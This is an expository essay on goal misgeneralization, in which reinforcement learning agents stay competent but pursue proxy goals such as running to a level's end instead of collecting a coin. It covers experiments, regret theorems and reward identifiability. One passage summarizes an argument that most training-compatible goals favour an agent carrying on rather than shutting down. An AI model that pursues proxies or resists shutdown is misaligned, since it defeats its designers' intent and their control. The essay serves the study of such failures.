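# Why training on more environments does not by itself settle what a reinforcement learning agent pursues

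## What makes a goal ambiguous in training, and why does wider training look like the cure?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves at a task by trial and error in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a computer desktop. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how, at each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a single number, the reward. Designers write the reward function, the rule that sets these numbers, to express what they want done. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has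 a higher expected return.

Most environments come in many versions. A maze game may have thousands of wall layouts, each with dozens of possible positions for the cheese that the agent has to find. A configuration (many papers say "level") is one fully specified version, with a particular wall layout and cheese position. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which a generator draws configurations during training. Deployment is the agent's use after training, and a distribution shift is any difference between the situations the agent met in training and those it meets in deployment.

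The standard example of what such a shift can reveal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin sits at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns reward. The game generates each level from a seed number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. This made it suitable for measuring how well agents handle levels they have never seen.

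Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, and it learned to run and jump to the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally went past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout training, giving 10 for the coin and zero for everything else. But in every training level, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had been the same event.

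A rerun of the experiment by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, shows how little the coin mattered. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The small difference plausibly reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's reward.

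What the agent had learned instead is harder to pin down than "go to the end" suggests. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached that wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent also had a second component, a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, coin or no coin. So one training run on one correct reward function had produced two proxy goals, "move right" in the policy and "be at the wall" in the critic. (A proxy goal is a reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training, but not elsewhere.)

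### A wrong goal is different from a lack of skill

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it no longer does anything sensible. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner bot that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal. It also led to a much lower score than the first, since an agent that stands still or wanders about scores around zero.

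Here, "goal" and "pursue" describe behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well; the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire anything. Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test. They ask whether the agent's path through the environment is more probable if it came from an optimizer for some reward function or from a fixed rule for reacting to the nearest cells. If the optimizer makes the path more probable but the reward is low, they class the failure as one of goal. On hand-constructed gridworld paths, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

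Evidence from toy mazes suggests that agents' behaviour outside training is hard to dismiss as noise, and may be orderly enough to deserve the word "goal". Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents, each of which had learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, or two such objects one after the other. They then offered every agent 276 pairings of objects and scored each object separately for each agent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, even though training had not required the agents to rank objects.

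### What people want and what the agent learned

The statement that "several goals fit the training data" can describe two kinds of uncertainty. The first, reward ambiguity, arises when several reward functions fit the evidence about what people want. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice wants a program to book her flights and shows it two of her past choices. The program describes each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night, then searches for weights on these features that reproduce her choices. On the first occasion, she chose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. On the second, she chose a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop daytime flight at 7. Alice's true weights are −1 for price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night.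 But weights of +1, −5 and +2 reproduce both choices equally well, because a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain them. A program that settles on those weights will book expensive night flights for Alice, who dislikes both high prices and flying at night.

The other uncertainty concerns the agent, and it remains even when what people want is clear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. The designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese, and the reward function rewarded exactly that. But "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" both explained everything the trained mouse did in those mazes, and when the cheese moved, the mouse went to the corner. Goal ambiguity means that several goals would explain the agent's good behaviour in training, even if the reward signal was correct. Both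 uncertainties can occur in one system, and Shah and colleagues class the flight program's mistake as goal misgeneralization because the program acts on the weights it has inferred. The two still need different remedies, since more evidence about Alice would help the flight program, whereas the mouse's designers already knew what they wanted.

A flawed reward function is a separate problem from a misgeneralized goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a flawed reward function scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

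Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of goals that training leaves open. They represent a goal as a reward vector, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward vector for which the trained agent takes the action with the highest expected reward in each state it visited in training. For CoinRun, the set includes reward vectors that favour the coin and reward vectors that favour the end of the level, because the coin was at the end of the level in every state the agent visited in training.

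Training puts few limits on the rewards of states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar argue that one can shuffle these rewards and the reward vector will still belong to the set of goals compatible with training. This claim is slightly too strong, since a large reward on an unvisited state next to a visited one could make some untried action better than the one the agent takes. It does hold when the new situation is far from the old ones. They consider an agent that must choose in such a situation between shutting down and carrying on. If there are *n* suitable states that it could reach and keep returning to, carrying on is the better choice under at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible goals, provided that rewards are never negative and later rewards count for nearly as much as earlier ones.

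To turn this proportion into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from the set at random. They call this a simplification, and it is a large one. Real training methods have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, so knowing which goals are compatible with training does not settle which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect the bias to favour proxies that rest on simpler features or yield reward more often along the way, but its direction is hard to predict. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally guided the agents more strongly than colour. Colour mattered more when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

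### Configurations that separate the goals

If the trouble is that two goals agree on everything in training, the natural response is to find configurations where they disagree. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise, again with a mouse in a maze, except that their corner is the top left. Write $\theta$ for a configuration, $\pi$ for a policy, $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy goal. $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the return that the policy can expect in that configuration when $R$ supplies the rewards. A configuration is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

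$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

When the cheese is in the corner, every optimal route to the corner is also an optimal route to the cheese, so no amount of training there can penalize a mouse for aiming at the corner instead of the cheese.

A configuration is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some margin $C$:

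$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}$$

If the cheese is in the opposite corner, a mouse that runs to the top left and stays there gets nothing. The margin in the definition excludes trivial disagreements. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.999 for each step of delay. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese in 30 steps instead of 10 loses about 0.02, while a mouse that never reaches the cheese loses about 0.99. The definition also requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy do badly. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a corner-seeking mouse may pick up the cheese by luck, and training there won't correct its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such configurations "possibly" distinguishing.

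These definitions explain how an agent could see 100,000 CoinRun levels and still learn the wrong thing. The levels varied in their terrain and monsters but not in the position of the coin, so they were all non-distinguishing for the choice between "coin" and "right-hand end". The agent learned to run and jump from the variety in terrain and monsters. Langosco and colleagues list such variety among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that trains on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and then fails outright when anything changes.

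### The case for covering everything

Hence the remedy: train on the missing situations too. Shah and colleagues put more diverse training data first among their proposed mitigations, and experiments in which the coin's position varied during training support them. In its strongest form the argument is a short proof. Let the training distribution $\Lambda$ give every configuration some positive probability, and let the reward be right in each. Define the regret $G^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ as the gap between the best achievable return in a configuration and the return the policy gets there. Average regret over training is then

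$$G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda) = \sum_{\theta} \Lambda(\theta)\, G^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. If the agent can see which configuration it is in, one policy can act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible average regret is zero and a perfectly optimized policy reaches it. A policy that loses reward by heading for the corner instead of the cheese in even one configuration out of a billion has positive average regret, so it is not optimal. The same is true of a policy that follows any other proxy and loses reward in some configuration as a result.

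Some ambiguity remains, but it is harmless. Two reward functions that favour the same behaviour in every configuration can never be told apart, but nobody who cares about what the agent does needs to do so. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about learning rewards from human data, where ambiguity is not a problem as long as all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to identical outcomes.

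The proof is valid, so any objection to the remedy must be to the proof's premises. It assumes that designers can generate every configuration the agent will ever meet and train on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume something weaker, that designers can train in distinguishing configurations once they have identified them, and suggest using simulators and learned world models to do so. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in every configuration, including the strange ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this too for distinguishing configurations, but they admit that a reward function may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. Finally, the agent must be able to tell configurations apart, because a mouse that cannot see where the cheese is cannot adjust its route to reach it.

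Real training most obviously violates the premise of perfect optimization, because it stops when the policy is good enough, say within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return. Suppose that rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that one training configuration in a thousand is distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, the objective does not rule that mouse out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever the share of distinguishing configurations in training is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy is approximately optimal in training yet pursues the proxy optimally in deployment. Its shortfall on the intended goal in deployment exceeds $C$ times the share of distinguishing configurations there. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy,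 which depends on inductive bias.

The separating configurations therefore have to turn up in training often enough to affect the result, not just be included in the training distribution. Outside small mazes, this is hard for three practical reasons: the space of configurations is too large to cover, training environments share restrictions that nobody has noticed, and the world changes after training ends.

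## How much does wider training help when designers know what to vary?

Wider training is most likely to work when the designers already know the proxy. If they know that the agent runs to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin, they can generate levels with the coin elsewhere, mix them into training and see how many it takes to change the agent's behaviour. Researchers first tried this in 2022, on CoinRun and on a maze. It worked in both, but the agents needed very different amounts of extra variety.

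Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin lay at a random place during training instead of at the end of the level. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization when it missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often reduced it further.

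When altered levels made up 2% of training, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost less than 2% of the total reward, because it would often have run into the coin anyway. If it hit the coin as often as the random script did in Armstrong and colleagues' rerun, it would have missed it in only about 45% of the altered levels and lost a little under 1%. A penalty of roughly that size was evidently enough to make a large difference to what the agents pursued.

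Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the frequency. They placed the coin at a random horizontal position between some starting point and the right-hand end, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and let it drop until it landed on something solid. They trained ten agents per setting and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

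Varying the coin's position within that range displaced it in about two-thirds of the training levels, compared with 2% in the other experiment. The coin moved in steps of 10%, so it had three possible positions, two of them short of the end. More strikingly, the agents collected coins in the first four-fifths of a level, where they had never seen one during training.

Designers can try the same approach on other known proxies. Shah and colleagues report that the developers of the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it becomes selective about whom to follow. They also describe a gridworld agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and report that training it on longer episodes fixed this.

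### A maze that needed much more variety

The maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues is less encouraging. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right-hand corner and increased the size of the region from 1 to 16 across training runs. They tested each agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer always leads to the cheese once the cheese can lie beside the corner.

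A likely explanation is that a slightly different proxy, "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese nearby," still worked in every training maze, however many of them had the cheese outside the exact corner. A maze with the cheese two squares from the corner distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, but not from this more flexible proxy. Designers who add variety to rule out the proxy they have in mind may therefore fail to rule out a similar one.

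A restricted range does not always keep agents from generalizing. The CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues trained under a similar restriction and generalized well. The game's layout may have helped. A CoinRun character starts at the left and passes most of the level on its way to the end, so a coin in an unfamiliar place still lies roughly on its route. By contrast, a mouse that heads for the upper right may never come near cheese in the lower left.

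### How rare can the separating configurations be?

Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues explored this gap in three environments of their own, all mazes on a 13-by-13 grid where each square had a 25% chance of being a wall. For each environment, they wrote one generator for configurations that are at least approximately non-distinguishing and another for configurations that are mostly distinguishing. During training, each maze came from the distinguishing generator with probability $\alpha$ and from the other with probability $1-\alpha$.

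Cheese in the Corner is the familiar maze with the cheese usually in the top left-hand corner. The distinguishing generator puts the cheese on any open square.

Cheese on a Dish adds a dish to the maze, and the cheese usually lies on it. The distinguishing generator places the two independently, so the agent can reach the dish and find no cheese. Reaching either object ends the episode, so an agent that goes to an empty dish cannot correct its mistake. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids that mark where things are. To make failure more likely, the researchers included six identical grids for the dish but only one for the cheese. Without the extra copies, the agent would have no reason to favour one object over the other.

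In Keys and Chests, a mouse collects keys and spends one to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so grabbing every key is usually sensible. The distinguishing generator produces mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where a mouse that values keys for their own sake makes long detours for keys it can never use. Langosco and colleagues built the original version, which had twice as many chests as keys in training and the reverse in the test. Their agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

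Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained agents by domain randomization, drawing configurations at random from a fixed, deliberately varied distribution. They varied $\alpha$, the proportion of training mazes that were distinguishing, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested every agent on 256 mazes from the distinguishing generator. Agents misgeneralized until $\alpha$ reached about 0.1 in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 0.01 in Cheese on a Dish.

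The agents that scored poorly were still skilled. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in the distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish instead of the cheese. Keys and Chests has no equally clear measure of the proxy, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. In a maze with three chests, a mouse with more than three keys is collecting too many.

Percentages make the evidence look scarcer than it was. Each training update used a fresh batch of 256 mazes for 128 steps each, and a run in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, or about 1.5 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 15,000 of these came from the distinguishing generator. About 7% of that generator's mazes wall the cheese off completely, so agents can't learn from them, but the agents still ran to the corner after training on many thousands of mazes in which that was a mistake. An average batch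 contained two or three distinguishing mazes and more than 250 in which the corner was the right destination. At the lowest share, 0.00001, an entire run would include only about 16 distinguishing mazes.

An agent also does not switch from the proxy to the intended goal all at once. The researchers took one maze layout, put the cheese in each of 122 positions and recorded how often a trained agent collected it. Agents trained on a larger share of distinguishing mazes succeeded at more of the positions, but some still failed at certain ones. An agent can therefore score well on average in distinguishing mazes and still ignore the cheese in particular places.

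Training only on distinguishing configurations doesn't solve the problem either. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on mazes with many keys and few chests did worse when keys were scarce, which was the ordinary case but one they had never seen in training.

### Why a proxy can survive the evidence against it

These results fit the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues about training that stops within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return. Suppose that returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training distribution consists of configurations that are distinguishing by a margin $C$, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the distinguishing share is a larger number, $\beta$. Write $\pi^{*}$ for a policy that is optimal for the intended goal $R$ in every configuration. Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there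 is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy optimally throughout deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \geq V^{R}(\pi^{*};\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < V^{R}(\pi^{*};\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

The first inequality implies that $\pi$ is good enough for training to produce it, and the second implies that it falls short in deployment by more than $\beta C$.

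The proof constructs such a policy one configuration at a time. In every non-distinguishing configuration, $\pi$ does whatever is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the intended goal. In every distinguishing configuration, at least one optimal way to pursue the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than $C$, and $\pi$ takes it. A single policy can combine these choices because the agent can see which configuration it is in.

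In training, $\pi$ loses reward only in the distinguishing configurations, which make up a share $\alpha$ of the total. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it can lose at most 1 in each, and its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of configurations, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

Suppose a mouse can earn 1 in every maze by reaching the cheese, ignoring the small cost of delay. Let 1% of the training mazes be distinguishing, so $\alpha = 0.01$, and let the tolerance be $\varepsilon = 0.02$. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there earns 1 in 99% of the training mazes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. The best possible average is 1, so any policy that averages at least 0.98 counts as approximately optimal, including this one. If every maze in deployment has the cheese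 in a place that this mouse never visits, its return there is 0, which is 1 below the best possible return, compared with 0.01 below in training.

Raising $\alpha$ to 0.03 would disqualify this mouse, since its average return in training would fall to 0.97. A mouse that ignores the cheese in only 60% of the distinguishing mazes would still qualify, because it loses 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018, which is within the tolerance. In general, if each failure loses the full reward of 1, a mouse can fail in up to a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the distinguishing mazes and stay within the tolerance. Even if distinguishing mazes make up 10% of training, a mouse can fail in one in five of them with the same tolerance. If deployment consists only of the mazes where it fails, it still earns nothing. The blind spots in the cheese experiment are what one would expect if training tolerates such partial failures.

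Whether the proxy survives also depends on how much reward each failure loses. If pursuing the proxy loses only $L$ on average in a distinguishing configuration, its average loss in training is $\alpha L$, and the proxy can survive with a larger share of these configurations than the theorem's condition suggests. This may help explain the high threshold in Keys and Chests, where each step of delay multiplies the reward for a chest by 0.999. A 50-step detour for useless keys therefore reduces that reward by only about 5%, unless the mouse runs out of time.

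### Possible does not mean likely

Failure is not guaranteed when the share of distinguishing configurations is below $\varepsilon$, because a mouse that always goes to the cheese also meets the tolerance. Which mouse training produces still depends on inductive bias.

Experiments with the dish show how much this bias can matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of grids for the dish while keeping the mazes and rewards the same. When the dish had a single grid, like the cheese, domain randomization was somewhat robust to goal misgeneralization even at small values of $\alpha$. Adding grids for the dish made misgeneralization much more common. The theorem applied equally in every case, because a dish-seeking policy would have lost the same reward in training, but with more grids the network came to rely on the dish more readily.

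This finding also limits how far the 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish generalizes. The threshold was measured with an agent that had six grids for the dish, and a different display of the same mazes would have given a different number. A designer who measured the necessary share with one camera or input format would have to measure it again after changing either.

### Training for longer

Longer training is one way to shrink the tolerance without changing the distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million in Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization had been most robust. The agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when one maze in a thousand was a distinguishing maze. This is consistent with the theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and so limit how much reward it can lose by pursuing a proxy.

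Longer training also includes more distinguishing mazes, even if their share stays the same. If the batches stayed the same size, a run of 1,500 million steps with one distinguishing maze in a thousand contained about 12,000 of them. A run of 200 million steps with one in a hundred, which was enough in the main experiment, contained about 16,000. The similarity suggests that the total number of such mazes may matter as well as their share. However, the extended runs covered only one environment, with three agents per setting.

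At lower shares of distinguishing mazes, the extra training brought diminishing returns. Even 1,500 million steps reduced the failure less than most methods that choose configurations by regret did in 200 million. Designers who know what to vary can double the number of distinguishing mazes by changing one probability in the generator, instead of using twice the computing time to train for longer.

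### Why the necessary share differs between tasks

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Cheese on a Dish needed about 1%, and the other two environments needed about 10%. How much reward the agent loses with each failure may explain the result in Keys and Chests, but it cannot explain the gap between the two cheese environments, because the mouse gets no reward whether it waits in the corner or goes to an empty dish.

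A more plausible reason is how much the agent has to learn from the rare configurations. In Cheese on a Dish, the dish and the cheese appear all over the maze in ordinary training, so the mouse already knows how to reach any open square and only has to learn which object to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training has a single destination, so the mouse must learn from the rare mazes both that the cheese matters and how to reach every other part of the grid. CoinRun resembles Cheese on a Dish, since an agent that can run and jump to the end can usually reach a coin along the way. The maze with the growing region resembles Cheese in the Corner, and there too the agent needed a lot of variety.

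If this explanation is right, some of the failures in Cheese in the Corner are partly failures of skill. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for agents that could carry out the intended task in the new situation, at least after a little tuning. A mouse that has only ever learned routes to the corner may not meet that condition. If it lacks the skill, practice with other destinations would help, even in mazes that don't distinguish the cheese from the proxy. But if the mouse has the skill and ignores the cheese, only mazes that distinguish the two would help.

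Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeated Cheese in the Corner with a distinguishing generator that kept the cheese in the rare mazes within a limited area around the corner. They varied the size of this area and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization scored poorly at every size they tried, so widening the area did not make up for the rarity of the mazes.

Designers who know the proxy can proceed by trial and error, raising the share of distinguishing configurations and testing the agent on a separate set of them until it stops failing. They need to test again for each new task, because a share that was enough in one task may not be enough in another. But the test depends on knowing which configurations to include, and Shah and colleagues consider this the core weakness of the remedy, since it is difficult to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity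 before deployment.

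## Can several environments determine the reward function people have in mind?

Varied environments can also help with reward ambiguity, the uncertainty about what people want. More choices like the first two would not have helped the program that booked Alice's flights, because a dislike of stops would have explained those too. The program needed to see her choose between two flights with the same number of stops.

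Inverse reinforcement learning, the general form of this problem, infers a reward function from behaviour, usually that of an "expert" assumed to act well by that reward function. (Inverse reward design instead treats a reward function that designers wrote as evidence of what they want.) Watching one expert in one environment is almost never enough to identify the reward function, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal.

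### Ambiguity that never matters and ambiguity that more environments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two kinds. The first, representational unidentifiability, comes from changes to the reward function that don't affect behaviour in any environment. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent would act identically under both sets in every environment. Amin and Singh prove that, for rewards that depend only on the state, such shifting and rescaling are the only changes that never affect behaviour. They set aside reward functions that are the same everywhere, which no observation can rule out because they make all behaviour optimal.

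Experimental unidentifiability arises when behaviour in the observed environments fits several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In one example, an agent in a small grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, and some of those paths pass through a square *y*. This behaviour could mean that only *x* is rewarding or that *y* is rewarding too. A second arrangement of walls shows that *y* is rewarding. A third shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

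A learner that can design further environments freely can remove almost all of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. A single environment can hold all the pairs, and each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The learner uses binary search to find an $\alpha$ at which the agent is nearly indifferent, and $1-\alpha$ is then that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

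The number of environments needed grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the precision. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents still ran to the corner after training on thousands of mazes that distinguished the corner from the intended goal. The learner here needs so few environments partly because it rules out a reward function as soon as one observation contradicts it.

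Amin and Singh consider such freedom unrealistic, so they also study a learner that must pick from a fixed set of environments. It picks the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions that are still possible, watches the agent there, and repeats. They prove that this greedy rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more environments.

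Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid where the learner could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random layouts left the reward estimate for some square off by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random generators. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The random generators also seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that the mazes these generators typically produced may have provided no more information.

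### An example with two weights

The example of the cheese and the corner shows what each environment contributes. Suppose that a person steers the mouse and ends each run on a square of their choice. The reward for the run is $w_{\text{cheese}}$ if that square has cheese, plus $w_{\text{corner}}$ if it is the corner. We assume for now that delay does not reduce the reward. The intended goal has weights $(w_{\text{cheese}}, w_{\text{corner}}) = (1, 0)$, and the corner proxy has $(0, 1)$.

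When the cheese is in the corner, a run ends with both or with neither. If the person steers to the corner, all that follows is

$$w_{\text{cheese}} + w_{\text{corner}} \geq 0.$$

The intended goal and the proxy both satisfy this inequality. So do the weights (−1, 2), which describe someone who dislikes cheese but tolerates it to reach the corner. A thousand more mazes of this type would give the same inequality.

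If the cheese is moved somewhere else and the person goes to it, then $w_{\text{cheese}} \geq w_{\text{corner}}$, which rules out (0, 1) and (−1, 2). But the weights (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5) all remain, so we still can't tell whether the person likes the corner, doesn't care about it or dislikes it.

In a maze with a corner and no cheese, an optimal demonstrator who goes to the corner must have $w_{\text{corner}} \geq 0$, and one who stays away must have $w_{\text{corner}} \leq 0$. If the same demonstrator goes to the corner on some runs and stays away on others, the weight must be zero.

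If the weight is positive, finding its size takes more mazes, with varied distances to the corner and the cheese to test different ratios of their weights. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10% and the run ends when the person reaches either the corner or the cheese. If the corner is 4 steps away and the cheese is 11 steps away in the other direction, choosing the corner makes sense only if $w_{\text{corner}}$ is at least $0.9^{7}$, or about 0.48, times $w_{\text{cheese}}$.

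### Why the layout limits what feedback can reveal

We can generalize these inequalities by describing each path by its features, here one number for cheese and one for the corner. If $\Delta\Phi$ is the first path's features minus the second's, a person with weights $w$ prefers the first path when $w^{\top}\Delta\Phi$ is positive. With the cheese in the corner, the only difference between paths that matters is (1, 1), so adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the weights leaves $w^{\top}\Delta\Phi$ unchanged. An environment can remove ambiguity about the weights only along directions in which its feasible paths differ.

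Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment allows a feature difference that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce, then some wrong reward function agrees with all the feedback the first environment could produce but conflicts with feedback from the second. To construct this function, they take the part of the new difference that is perpendicular to all the old ones, and add a large enough positive or negative multiple of it to the true weights. This leaves every preference in the first environment unchanged but reverses at least one in the second.

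Differences in every direction are necessary but not sufficient to determine the weights. The maze with the cheese away from the corner allowed differences in both directions, but the person's choice was still consistent with a range of weights.

To see how much the layout matters, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 grids of six squares, each with two types of square and a randomly placed end point. For every grid, they computed which weights were compatible with all optimal demonstrations. The compatible weights formed a thin wedge for some grids and a much larger region for others. More demonstrations in the same grid would not have reduced the region further, because the calculation already included every optimal one.

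### Experts who face different dynamics

A learner often has no say over the environments and simply observes experts who happen to work under different conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of whether the conditions differ enough. Their experts share a reward function $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each maximizes return plus a bonus of known weight $\lambda$ for varying its actions, so it takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. For expert $i$, let $\pi^i$ be the policy, $\gamma_i$ the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward, $T^i$ the probabilities of moving between states, and $v^i(s)$ the value the expert can expect from state $s$, bonus included. Then

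$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi^i(a \mid s) + v^i(s) - \gamma_i \sum_{s'} T^i(s' \mid s,a)\, v^i(s').$$

With one expert, any choice of values $v^1$ produces a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly, so one number per state remains free. With two experts, the right-hand sides must agree for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations in $2|S|$ unknown values, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The two experts determine the reward function up to an added constant exactly when

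$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

Each row of blocks belongs to one action. A rank of $2|S|-1$ means that the equations determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. In a grid of 100 squares, two experts met this condition when one expert's moves went in a random direction with probability 0.2 and the other's with probability 0.4.

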